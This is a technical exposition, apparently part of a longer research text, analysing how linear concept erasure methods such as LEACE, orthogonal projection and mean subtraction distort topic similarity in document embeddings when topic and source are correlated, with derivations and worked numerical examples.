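# Does linear concept erasure also remove semantic content? The bias that debiasing can add to topic similarity

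## Document embeddings, confounders and linear erasure

Linear concept erasure removes one attribute of a text, such as its language or source archive, from the numbers a language model uses to represent it. Researchers who pool documents from several sources use it before comparing them, so that texts on the same subject end up close together regardless of source. The technique needs only linear algebra and takes little compute. It is less clear whether it leaves the information about a text's subject intact.

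*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical use of linear erasure. A political scientist wants to group texts by subject from two American collections: senators' posts on Twitter and summaries of bills in Congress. Fan and colleagues took 5,000 texts from each collection, computed a numerical representation of each text, and sorted them with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres (here 25). Some clusters consisted mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries, because the differences between the two sources outweighed the differences between subjects. After a linear projection removed the information about the source, the clusters mixed the two collections more evenly and still grouped texts by subject. One set of sampled texts, for example, dealt with immigration.

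The source acts here as a confounder, an attribute that affects measured similarity but is not of interest to the researcher. Fan and colleagues trace the problem partly to training. Developers often train embedding models on batches of text pairs that each come from a single source. This trains the model to distinguish texts within a source but does little to make it place different sources in the same region. Confounders affect search as well as clustering. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) lists earlier findings that multilingual search favours results in the language of the query, and that some search models rank machine-written text above comparable human writing.

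### Embeddings and similarity

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of hundreds of numbers, that a model assigns to a text. Training places texts with similar meanings near one another. A single number in the list usually has no meaning of its own. An attribute such as topic or language corresponds more closely to a direction, which is a particular combination of numbers that change together.

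Three common measures for comparing two embeddings x₀ and x₁ are the dot product, the cosine and Euclidean distance. The dot product, written x₀ᵀx₁, multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. If every embedding has length 1, as Fan and colleagues assume, all three measures give the same similarity ranking, because the cosine equals the dot product and the squared distance is 2 − 2x₀ᵀx₁. Erasure changes the lengths of different vectors by different amounts, so the three measures can give different rankings afterwards.

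To show how a source distorts similarity, Fan and colleagues write the embedding X of a random document as a sum:

X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + ε

Z is the topic, C the source, U stands for confounders that nobody has recorded, and ε is noise. The matrices B_z, B_c and B_u are loadings: they give the directions in which each ingredient moves the embedding, and how far. All the ingredients have mean zero. With U and the noise left out, the dot product of two documents expands into four terms:

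x₀ᵀx₁ = z₀ᵀB_zᵀB_z z₁ + z₀ᵀB_zᵀB_c c₁ + c₀ᵀB_cᵀB_z z₁ + c₀ᵀB_cᵀB_c c₁

Only the first term measures topic similarity. With two sources, the last term is positive for any two documents from the same source and negative for any two from different sources, regardless of topic. If the source loadings are long compared with the topic loadings, the last term dominates. This can happen in practice. In a set of Swiss court summaries in German and French, Fan and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation in the embeddings separated the two languages almost exactly.

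### Linear guardedness

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) counted an attribute as removed if no linear classifier could predict it from the embeddings more accurately than always guessing the majority class. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) use a more general criterion, which they call linear guardedness. Embeddings linearly guard the source if no linear predictor of it achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under every convex loss function, including those used in ordinary linear and logistic regression.

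Belrose and colleagues proved that the embeddings guard the source exactly when every source has the same mean embedding, so checking this doesn't require testing every predictor and every convex loss. When the means are equal, replacing each document's embedding with the mean of its source gives every document the same embedding, and any linear predictor then gives the same answer for all of them. Because the loss is convex, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss, so the original predictor was no better than some constant guess. Conversely, they show that if the means differ, a constant guess is not optimal under cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression.

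The condition that the two means are equal can also be written using covariance, which is easier to calculate with. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. Let C be 1 for tweets and 0 for bill summaries, and let p be the share of tweets. Then s = Cov(X, C) is a vector containing the covariance of C with each number in the embedding X. It equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean tweet embedding and the mean bill summary embedding, so s is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

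An eraser is a fitted map x → Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so

Cov(PX + b, C) = P Cov(X, C) = Ps

and the eraser achieves linear guardedness if and only if Ps = 0. In other words, P must send the mean-difference direction to zero.

Most erasers do this with a projection, a linear map that has no further effect when applied a second time. A shadow cast on flat ground is an example. The direction of the light is the kernel, since moving a point along it doesn't change its shadow, and the ground is the range, where all the shadows lie. The projection is orthogonal if the light hits the ground at a right angle and oblique if it hits at a slant. Linear guardedness requires s to lie in the kernel but leaves the choice of range open, and the erasers compared below differ largely in which range they use.

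*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds on the documents used to fit the eraser, but not automatically on new ones. A linear classifier trained to its optimum on the fitting data will score exactly at chance by construction, so that score is no evidence about anything else. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the source. Guardedness also applies to the collection as a whole and may not hold within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies that guards gender overall, although a linear classifier can still pick out gender among the nurses alone.

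### From gender directions to LEACE

Linear erasure began with word embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, compared ten pairs such as "she" and "he" in embeddings trained on Google News, found one direction that accounted for most of the differences, and set the component along it to zero for words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then showed that gender could still be recovered from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. In response, Ravfogel and colleagues devised iterative nullspace projection in 2020. This method trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects the embeddings onto the classifier's kernel, and repeats until linear classifiers no longer work. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender fell from 100%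 to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Each round also discards one or more dimensions, which may contain useful information. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore replaced the sequence with a game between a predictor trained to recover the attribute and an orthogonal projection of fixed size chosen to prevent it. In 2023, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaced the search with a formula, which can remove far fewer dimensions than iterative projection. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech categories from a language model's embeddings, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of iterative projection took out 360 without fully erasing the categories.

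### The LEACE formula

Among all the erasers that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least. It solves

minimise E‖PX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(PX + b, C) = 0

where E denotes the average over documents. Write μ for the mean embedding and Σ = Cov(X) for the matrix of covariances among the numbers in the embedding. Let W = Σ^(−1/2), and let a superscript + mark the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse wherever one exists. The solution is

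P = I − W⁺(W Σ_XC)(W Σ_XC)⁺W, b = μ − Pμ

Here Σ_XC is the general form of s, with one column per source. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same P is optimal whichever inner product one uses to measure the size of the change, so the result does not depend on a choice of units. For two sources, with Σ invertible, the formula reduces to

P = I − s sᵀΣ⁻¹ / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The matrix P maps s to zero, since Ps = s − s = 0. It removes one dimension, and in general, erasure with k sources removes at most k − 1.

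The matrix W whitens the embeddings, which means it rescales and recombines their coordinates so that all have the same variance and no two are correlated. LEACE then uses an orthogonal projection to remove the direction related to the source, and undoes the whitening. In the original coordinates, the result is generally an oblique projection.

The vector Σ⁻¹s contains the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts the source from the embedding. LEACE uses that regression to estimate how much "source" each document contains, and subtracts a matching multiple of s. Documents may also vary along s for reasons unrelated to their source. The regression uses the rest of the embedding to correct for this variation, whereas a simpler method would use only the document's position along s.

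Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-number embeddings. The first number is +1 or −1 at random. The second is the first plus the source, which is also +1 or −1 and is independent of the first number. Suppose the first number stands for the topic, with immigration as +1 and health as −1, and the source is +1 for tweets and −1 for bills. Only the second number covaries with the source, so s = (0, 1).

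| Document | Original embedding | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet on immigration | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bill on immigration | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tweet on health | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bill on health | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the tweet and the bill on each topic coincide. Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE reconstructs as much of the second number as it can from the first, with a mean squared change of 1. The topic alone places immigration and health 2√2 (about 2.83) apart. LEACE keeps that distance, while orthogonal projection shortens it to 2. The table also shows that LEACE lengthens the immigration bill from 1 to about 1.41 and shortens the immigration tweet from about 2.24 to the same length.

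This is a favourable case, since topic and source are independent and there is no noise.

### Two simpler erasers

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call orthogonal projection along the mean difference Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The method computes the mean embedding of each source, takes the difference δ, scales it to a unit vector w, and replaces each embedding x with x − (xᵀw)w. In their tests on gender in word embeddings, one projection achieved what took iterative projection 10 to 15 rounds, and it disturbed the neighbourhoods of words less. Because the source means are equal after projection, the method guards the source as fully as LEACE does.

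The other alternative subtracts each source's mean and adds back the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues call this the oracle form of LEACE because it requires the true source label of every document it is applied to, including new ones, whereas LEACE needs labels only for the documents used to fit it. Given the labels, the oracle form achieves zero covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change.

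With two sources, all of these erasers shift a document along the same line, the mean difference δ. They differ in how far they shift it:

| Eraser | Multiple of δ subtracted from x | Needs the label of each new document? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (mean subtraction) | C − p | yes |
| Orthogonal projection | δᵀ(x − μ) / (δᵀδ) | no |
| LEACE | δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) | no |

(For orthogonal projection the table uses centred embeddings. Without centring, the result differs by a shift that is the same for every document.)

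The methods in the first and last rows are closely related. LEACE replaces the true label with a regression estimate, then divides by R², the share of the variance in the source that the regression explains. Because the estimate varies less than the label, some covariance between the embedding and the source would remain without this division. The mean squared change under LEACE is therefore 1/R² times the change under the oracle form. When the embedding predicts the source well, R² is close to 1 and the two methods nearly agree. In the four-document example, R² is exactly 1, so subtracting the means gives the same result as LEACE.

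The oracle form has a drawback beyond the need for labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that mean subtraction can make the source easier for a nonlinear model to detect. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values. Adding 0.15 for every bill and subtracting 0.15 for every tweet may well make the two means equal, but the decimals now identify each document's source. In the group's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data modified by mean subtraction often extracted the erased attribute better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot add information in this way because it applies the same transformation to every document, whatever its label.

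### What happens to the topic

Fan and colleagues apply LEACE to their linear model and find that the source term drops out of the dot product. Erasure also generally improved clustering and retrieval in their tests. But it turns the topic term B_z z into PB_z z, and P was chosen without reference to the topic. Fan and colleagues note that the two terms may differ, depending on how strongly and in what way topic and source are related, and that LEACE "might also add bias to similarity metrics" as a result. They do not say how large the bias would be or which pairs of documents it would affect.

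Their derivation assumes that topic and source are uncorrelated. Pooled collections give little reason to expect this, since senators may not tweet about immigration and health in the same proportions in which they legislate on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 2016. The words "mathematician" and "geometry" both have strong male associations in their embeddings, but the words are also similar for good reasons unrelated to gender, and Bolukbasi and colleagues conceded that such influences can be hard to separate. More recently, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, built an eraser to protect a useful label during removal. For document similarity, it remains to be worked out how far PB_z z departs from B_z z as the correlation between topic and source grows, and whether the resulting error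 can exceed the one that erasure was meant to correct.

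## How removing the source changes the topic component

In the linear model of Fan and colleagues, X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + ε, only one term of the dot product between two documents' embeddings compares their topics. Two of the unwanted terms pair one document's topic with the other's source, and these vanish if topic and source move the embedding in perpendicular directions. The term that pairs the two sources remains even then. Unrecorded confounders U, such as a text's formality or length, add five more terms.

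The unwanted terms can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) reports a test on 1,500 groups of parallel sentences in 18 languages. The researchers computed each sentence's cosine similarity to its translation and to an unrelated sentence in the same language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. These embeddings came from language models that had not been trained to measure similarity, so the share may well be lower for the models that Fan and colleagues used.

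The systematic error from the unwanted terms depends on how the source relates to the topic. If topic is independent of source, the source terms average to zero across all pairs of one document on immigration and one on health, because they are positive for some pairs and negative for others. They still disturb individual rankings, but they don't make any two topics look more alike than they are. If topic and source are related, documents on the same topic tend to share a source, and the terms no longer average to zero.

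### The assumption behind the erasure argument

The argument of Fan and colleagues that erasure removes the source depends on their assumption that Z, C, U and the noise are uncorrelated with one another. An eraser multiplies every loading by P, so the source term becomes PB_c C. If C is uncorrelated with everything else in the sum, then the covariance between embedding and source comes from the source term alone:

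Σ_XC = B_c Σ_CC

Linear guardedness requires PΣ_XC = 0, so PB_c = 0 and the erased embedding is PB_z Z + PB_u U + Pε. The dot product then has no terms containing C, and its topic term becomes z₀ᵀB_zᵀPᵀPB_z z₁.

Fan and colleagues warn that dependence between topic and source may make PB_z differ from B_z, but their model rules out that dependence. Under the model, PB_z can still differ from B_z, but only because of overlap between the loadings, together with noise or unrecorded confounders. If topic and source are correlated, Σ_XC no longer equals B_c Σ_CC, so PB_c need not be zero, and the step that deletes the source terms fails.

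### The residual topic

The argument can start again without the assumption. Let topic, source and unrecorded confounders be correlated in any way, and keep only the condition that the noise is uncorrelated with the source. All variables have mean zero, so the constant b in the eraser plays no part. The covariance between embedding and source now has three parts:

Σ_XC = B_z Σ_ZC + B_c Σ_CC + B_u Σ_UC

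With two sources, Σ_XC is a single direction, which the eraser must send to zero. A correlation between topic and source tilts this direction away from B_c and towards or away from the topic loadings. He et al. obtain a similar split without a linear model by dividing the covariance into a part found among documents on the same topic and a part that arises because the sources cover different topics.

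Setting PΣ_XC = 0 and solving for the source loading gives

PB_c = −(PB_z Σ_ZC + PB_u Σ_UC) Σ_CC⁻¹

Substituting this into PX = PB_z Z + PB_c C + PB_u U + Pε, and collecting terms, gives

PX = PB_z (Z − Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁻¹ C) + PB_u (U − Σ_UC Σ_CC⁻¹ C) + Pε

(If C has one indicator for every source, the indicators always add up to one and Σ_CC has no inverse. Dropping one indicator solves this.)

The derivation uses only the guardedness condition PΣ_XC = 0, so the result holds for any affine map that achieves guardedness, including LEACE and orthogonal projection along the mean difference.

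Erasure changes the topic component in two ways. It replaces the topic Z with the residual topic, Z − Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁻¹ C (the residual effect). It also changes the loadings from B_z to PB_z (the loading effect), so the same difference in residual topic moves the embedding in a different direction or by a different amount.

When the source is a category, such as tweet or bill, the best linear prediction of a document's topic from its source is the average topic of that source, so the residual topic measures how far the document departs from what its source usually covers. Suppose immigration counts as +1 and health as −1, and half the documents are tweets and half are bills. If three quarters of the tweets concern immigration and three quarters of the bills concern health, the average topic is +0.5 for tweets and −0.5 for bills. A tweet on immigration then has a residual topic of 0.5, while a bill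 on immigration, which is less typical of its source, has a residual topic of 1.5. After erasure, these two documents on the same topic differ by 1 on the topic scale, half the distance between immigration and health within either source.

The erased embeddings therefore still depend on the source. C remains in the formula, multiplied by −PB_z Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁻¹, because guardedness requires tweets and bills to have equal means. Tweets concern immigration more often than bills do, so without this term they would have a higher mean on any direction that still distinguishes the topics. Making the means equal requires shifting all the tweets back, including those on health.

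He and colleagues prove a version of this that does not depend on the linear model. Take any linear score computed from the erased embeddings. Let π₁ be the share of tweets that concern immigration and π₀ the share of bills. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean scores of tweets and bills on health, and let d₁ and d₀ be the amounts by which the mean score for immigration exceeds the mean score for health in each source. The mean score of all tweets is m₁ + π₁d₁, and that of all bills is m₀ + π₀d₀. Guardedness makes them equal, so

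m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

If the score separates the topics equally well in both sources, with d₁ = d₀ = d, the right-hand side is −(π₁ − π₀)d. In the example above, π₁ − π₀ is 0.5 and the topics are 2 apart, so the offset is −1, the same as in the linear model. He and colleagues conclude that when topic and source are associated, no linear score on guarded embeddings can both separate the topics on average and give the two sources equal means within each topic. The residual effect therefore follows from guardedness itself, and no choice of projection can avoid it as long as the erased embeddings keep a linear topic signal.

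Fan and colleagues leave open whether erasing the source reduces or increases the bias from unrecorded confounders, and the identity also helps with this question. Suppose bills are more formal than tweets and nobody has recorded formality. Erasure subtracts each source's average formality along with its average topic, which reduces the bias. Differences in formality among tweets, or among bills, remain in the embeddings, and their loadings PB_u may be larger or smaller than before.

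### Mean subtraction leaves the loadings alone

Subtracting each source's mean has a residual effect but no loading effect. EleutherAI derives the method as a regression that predicts the embedding from the source and keeps what is left over:

X′ = X − Σ_XC Σ_CC⁻¹ C

Inserting the three parts of Σ_XC makes the source loading cancel completely, since B_c C − B_c Σ_CC Σ_CC⁻¹ C = 0. What remains is

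X′ = B_z (Z − Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁻¹ C) + B_u (U − Σ_UC Σ_CC⁻¹ C) + ε

This has the same form as the general identity, with P replaced by the identity matrix. The topic loadings and the noise are unchanged. Mean subtraction moves all documents from one source by the same vector, so it preserves the differences between them and changes only comparisons across sources.

Multilingual search uses a version of the method called language-wise centering, which is a baseline in *SHIFT* (2026). For each language, it subtracts the mean embedding of the texts in that language from the embedding of every document and query. If the German texts are mostly court rulings and the French texts mostly news, the two means differ in subject as well as language, and centering removes both differences.

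Parallel texts avoid this problem because every language covers the same content, so Σ_ZC is zero by design. *Steering beyond Language* relies on them, subtracting the mean of each group of translations from its members and estimating the language directions from the remainders. Most pooled collections contain no parallel texts.

### How LEACE changes the topic loadings

With LEACE, a loading effect arises because its regression estimate of a document's source can respond to the topic.

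A small case isolates the effect. Let topic and source each be a single number with variance 1, and let them be uncorrelated. The residual topic is then the topic itself, and any change must come from the loadings. Let B_z and B_c have length 1, and let t be the cosine of the angle between them. There are no unrecorded confounders, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Then

Σ = B_z B_zᵀ + B_c B_cᵀ + σ²I, and s = Σ_XC = B_c

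The regression weights Σ⁻¹s that LEACE uses are proportional to

w = (1 + σ²)B_c − tB_z

To check this, multiply w by Σ. The terms in B_z cancel and a multiple of B_c is left. LEACE subtracts from any vector v the multiple wᵀv / wᵀB_c of the source direction. Applied to the topic loading, it gives

PB_z = B_z − kB_c, with k = wᵀB_z / wᵀB_c = σ²t / (1 + σ² − t²)

The number k measures how much the source estimate changes with one unit of topic, relative to how much it changes with one unit of source. If k is zero, the estimate doesn't depend on the topic, and removing the source leaves the topic loading unchanged.

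Without noise, k is zero for every t below 1. The regression can then separate topic and source perfectly, even if their loadings overlap heavily. It puts a negative weight on the topic direction, which exactly cancels the part of the topic that would otherwise look like source. This is why LEACE did no damage in the four-document example, even though the topic loading (1, 1) and the source loading (0, 1) are only 45 degrees apart.

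The cancellation becomes less useful as noise increases, because a weight on the topic direction also brings in the noise along that direction. The regression therefore reduces the negative weight relative to the weight on B_c. As the noise becomes very heavy, the regression uses little more than the document's position along B_c, and k approaches t. Orthogonal projection uses only that position at every noise level, so its k always equals t.

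With σ² = 1 and t = 0.5, the weights are 2B_c − 0.5B_z. Their response to topic is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and their response to source is 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the ratio of topic to source response is about 0.29. The table gives k for other amounts of noise at t = 0.5, and the resulting length of the topic loading, √(1 − 2kt + k²).

| Eraser | Noise variance σ² | k | Length of the topic loading |
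|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | any | 0 | 1 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LEACE | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| LEACE | 10 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Orthogonal projection | any | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The lengths differ by at most 13%, so the loading effect is modest at this degree of overlap, but it grows quickly as the loadings get closer together. At t = 0.9 with σ² = 1, k is 0.76 and the length of the topic loading falls to 0.46.

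Correlation between topic and source does not by itself change the topic loading. If there is no noise or unrecorded confounder and the loadings are not parallel, the embedding determines the source exactly. LEACE then gives the same result as mean subtraction, and PB_z = B_z. The source loading becomes PB_c = −B_z Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁻¹, which points along the topic loading instead of vanishing.

### Shorter loadings and lost information

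A shorter topic loading does not necessarily mean that less information about the topic survives. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, linear models fitted afresh to their outputs make identical predictions, provided the fitting uses no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) and has a unique solution. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of outputs. The amount of linear information lost therefore depends only on the kernel, and the range affects only how the remaining information is arranged.

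LEACE and orthogonal projection have the same kernel here, the line along B_c. At σ² = 1 and t = 0.5, LEACE leaves a topic loading about 3% longer than orthogonal projection, but it also stretches the noise along the topic loading by the same proportion. A regression fitted to predict the topic would do equally well on either version. The theorem does not cover mean subtraction, because it uses the source labels and is not a projection of the embedding alone.

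Similarity measures involve no such refitting. Holstege and colleagues point out that the range matters when a model's last layer stays fixed after erasure, because the old coefficients are then applied to embeddings with a new layout. The range also matters for cosines and distances, because they weight each direction according to the embeddings' length along it, and no later step corrects for directions that the eraser has stretched or shortened. Two erasers that are equivalent for a retrained classifier can therefore produce different neighbour rankings.

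LEACE does not always preserve the topic loadings better than orthogonal projection. The formula for k assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, and an unrecorded confounder breaks that assumption. Suppose that the topic and source loadings are at right angles, so t = 0, and that formality is an unrecorded confounder with variance 1. It is uncorrelated with both topic and source, and it moves embeddings along the direction halfway between the two loadings. The remaining noise has variance 0.5. Because formality makes the embedding's positions along B_z and B_c rise and fall together, the regression uses the position along B_z to correct for formality, and so it also responds to the topic. This gives k = −0.25, so LEACE changes the topic loading to B_z + 0.25B_c, while orthogonal projection would leave it unchanged.

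### Evidence for the linear model

All of these formulas except the result of He and colleagues assume that an embedding is a sum of separate contributions. For a simple kind of embedding, this assumption follows from a standard model of text. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) starts from a topic model, in which a document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a list of words with their probabilities. Each word in the document is an independent draw from this mixture, and the embedding is the average of the words' vectors.

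Let θ_k be the share of topic k in a document, and let c_k be the average word vector of topic k, with each word weighted by its probability. The expected embedding is then

θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K

A document's expected embedding is linear in its topic shares, with the vectors c_k as the topic loadings. This holds for any word vectors, even random ones. An actual document's embedding differs from the expected one because the document has a finite number of words, and the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Under this model, a 25-word tweet has four times the noise of a 400-word bill summary. The loading effect of LEACE should therefore be largest in short texts.

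Freyaldenhoven states that the derivation does not cover transformers, the neural networks behind current embedding models, which adjust each word's representation to its context. The derivation also does not account for a text's source. One could add the typical vocabulary of Twitter as another topic, and the embedding would remain a sum. But senators may also use different words for immigration on Twitter than in a bill. In that case, c_k itself depends on the source, and the topic loadings differ between the two collections.

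Direct tests on sentence embeddings give partial support. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, took 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a virtual assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location or film genre. They looked for linear combinations of the labels that correlate with linear combinations of the embedding's numbers. For two embedding models, one of them from OpenAI, the correlations were significantly higher than when they shuffled the labels among sentences. This shows that the embeddings have a linear part, but not that the rest is small. They also tested whether adding concept vectors could reconstruct the average embedding for a combination of concepts left out of the fitting, and found that it failed in some cases. The additive structure grew stronger through the layers of a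 transformer but declined at the top layer, from which embedding models usually take their output.

### Interactions between topic and source

A more demanding test measures how much of the variation in embeddings can be explained by adding a concept component and a language component. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports this for the translation model NLLB-200, using 13,635 single-word embeddings, one for each combination of concept and language. Concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance, and a constant shift for each language accounted for 25.7%. The remaining 29.6% depended on the particular combination. Because each combination has only one embedding, this remainder includes noise, such as inexact translations, and is therefore an upper limit on the interaction between concept and language. It is still larger than the language shift that mean subtraction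 removes.

Vectors from inside large language models also suggest an interaction. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compares topic vectors computed separately from texts in different languages. If the topic loadings were the same in every language, these vectors would point in the same direction apart from estimation error. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8, and adding the corresponding language vectors raised it. Estimation error may explain some of the gap from 1, and these vectors are internal states of text generators rather than document embeddings.

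An interaction between topic and source can produce an offset between the sources even when topic and source are uncorrelated, a case in which the additive model predicts none. Suppose half the tweets and half the bills concern immigration and the rest concern health. Suppose also that, after erasure, a linear score separates immigration from health by 2 points among bills but only 1 point among tweets. The equation of He and colleagues then gives an offset of m₁ − m₀ = 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Tweets on health score half a point above bills on health, and tweets on immigration score half a point below bills on immigration. These differences cancel in the overall means, so the embeddings satisfy guardedness even though tweets and bills on the same topic still score differently.

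### Unit-length embeddings

The unit-length scaling that Fan and colleagues assume creates its own interaction between topic and source. Suppose that topic and source are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, that their loadings have cosine t = 0.5, and that there is no noise. Before scaling, an embedding has length √(2 + 2t) ≈ 1.73 if topic and source have the same sign and √(2 − 2t) = 1 if they have opposite signs. Dividing by the length shrinks the topic contribution to 0.58 when the signs match and leaves it at 1 when they differ, so the topic loading now depends on the source.

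Scaling also changes the direction that an eraser removes. In this example, the covariance between the scaled embedding and the source is proportional to B_c − 0.27B_z, which contains some of the topic even though topic and source are independent. The distortion is smaller if all embeddings share a large common component, because their lengths before scaling are then more similar. An eraser fitted to the scaled embeddings still removes all covariance with the source on the fitting data, but the residual-topic formula holds only approximately.

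## How the shift grows with the correlation between topic and source

Linear erasure replaces each document's topic with its residual topic, the part that the source does not predict linearly. Two numbers per document are enough to show how the resulting shift grows with the correlation between topic and source.

### A two-number example

Let the topic Z be +1 for immigration and −1 for health, and let the source C be +1 for tweets and −1 for bill summaries. Each topic and each source accounts for half the documents. Z and C have correlation ρ ≥ 0. The embedding is X = (Z, C), without noise.

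If ρ is above zero, tweets mostly concern immigration and bills mostly concern health. Documents that fit this pattern are typical and make up (1 + ρ)/2 of the collection. The rest, tweets on health and bills on immigration, are atypical.

LEACE needs the covariance matrix of the embedding and the covariance between embedding and source. With a semicolon between rows, these are

Σ = [1, ρ; ρ, 1] and s = (ρ, 1)

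The first entry of s is ρ because the topic number covaries with the source, even though the source does not influence it. Since s is the second column of Σ, it follows that Σ⁻¹s = (0, 1) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 1. In other words, the regression predicts the source from the second number alone. The LEACE formula then gives

P = I − s sᵀΣ⁻¹ / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s) = [1, −ρ; 0, 0]

PX = (Z − ρC, 0)

The second number is now zero for every document, so a single number remains, Z − ρC, which is the residual topic.

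| Correlation ρ | Share of typical documents | Position of typical documents | Position of atypical documents | Variance of the erased embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±1 | ±1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 90% | ±0.2 | ±1.8 | 0.36 |

Texts on immigration have positive positions, and texts on health have negative ones. At ρ = 0.8, immigration tweets lie at 0.2 and immigration bills at 1.8, while health bills lie at −0.2 and health tweets at −1.8.

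Before erasure, the topic number averages ρ among tweets and −ρ among bills, so the eraser subtracts ρ from every tweet's number and adds ρ to every bill's. The subtraction moves immigration tweets from +1 towards zero and health tweets from −1 further away from zero. Because the two topics stay 2 apart within each source, a source can average zero only if its larger topic group is closer to zero than its smaller one. At ρ = 0.8, for example, 90% of tweets end up at 0.2 and the other 10% at −1.8, which gives an average of zero.

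LEACE produces the same positions along the topic loading in any noise-free embedding whose topic and source loadings are not parallel. In the two-number example, orthogonal projection along the mean difference divides all the positions by √(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.8 this shrinks them by 22%, but an atypical document still lies nine times as far from the centre as a typical one.

### Offset and lost variance

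The variance of Z − ρC is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². This is also the share of the topic's variance that a linear regression on the erased embedding can explain. Erasure therefore removes 25% of the linear topic information at ρ = 0.5 and 64% at ρ = 0.8.

The offset between sources appears at much lower correlations than the loss of variance does. Two documents on the same topic but from different sources end up 2ρ apart, while the gap between topics within a source is 2. At ρ = 0.1, the offset is therefore 10% of the topic gap, but the loss of variance is 1%. A researcher who checks an eraser by testing how well a regression recovers the topic could easily miss an offset of this size.

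Without noise, the loss affects only linear methods. As long as ρ is below 1, the sign of the erased number still gives the topic. If ρ is also above zero, the distance from the centre shows whether the document is typical, and a nonlinear method can combine the sign and the distance to identify the source. At ρ = 0 the source cannot be recovered, because tweets and bills occupy the same two positions.

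When the numbers are noisy, the smaller gap between typical documents makes their topics harder to classify. Suppose each of the two original numbers has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Before erasure, a classifier that uses the sign of the first number gets the topic wrong in about 0.04% of documents. After erasure, the best linear classifier uses the sign of Z − ρC plus noise. Its error rate is still 0.04% at ρ = 0, but rises to about 5% at ρ = 0.5 and 27% at ρ = 0.8. Nearly all the errors are on typical documents, which lie close to the boundary.

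As ρ approaches 1, the typical documents converge on zero, and the atypical ones approach ±2 but become rare. At ρ = 0.98, only one document in a hundred is atypical, and the fitted eraser depends heavily on these few. At ρ = 1 there are none, since every tweet is at (1, 1) and every bill is at (−1, −1). Tweets and bills then differ only along s. Guardedness requires the eraser to send s to zero, which puts all the documents at the same point. No eraser can separate topic from source here, because the two match in every document.

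A similar conflict arises in nonlinear erasure. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that if the content is statistically entangled with the attribute, some of the content reveals the attribute, so an eraser cannot remove the attribute completely and keep all the content. They tested this on synthetic data in which each item had three independent content numbers and an attribute with four possible values. The attribute depended only on the first content number, with a strength α that ran from 0 to 1 in nine steps. At each step, they trained a neural network to remove the attribute.

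A classifier could recover the attribute only at about chance level at every α. The first content number became gradually harder to recover as α increased, although most of it survived up to α = 0.5. This α is not the same quantity as ρ, but the slow initial decline resembles that of 1 − ρ². The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable throughout, which suggests that the damage stays confined when the content has many dimensions.

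### Many topics

Fan and colleagues clustered political texts from newspapers, bill summaries and executive orders, covering 21 topics. For each document in such a collection, let Z be a list of 21 indicators, with a 1 for the document's own topic and 0 for the others. The indicators always add up to 1, so they contain 20 independent contrasts, such as immigration versus health.

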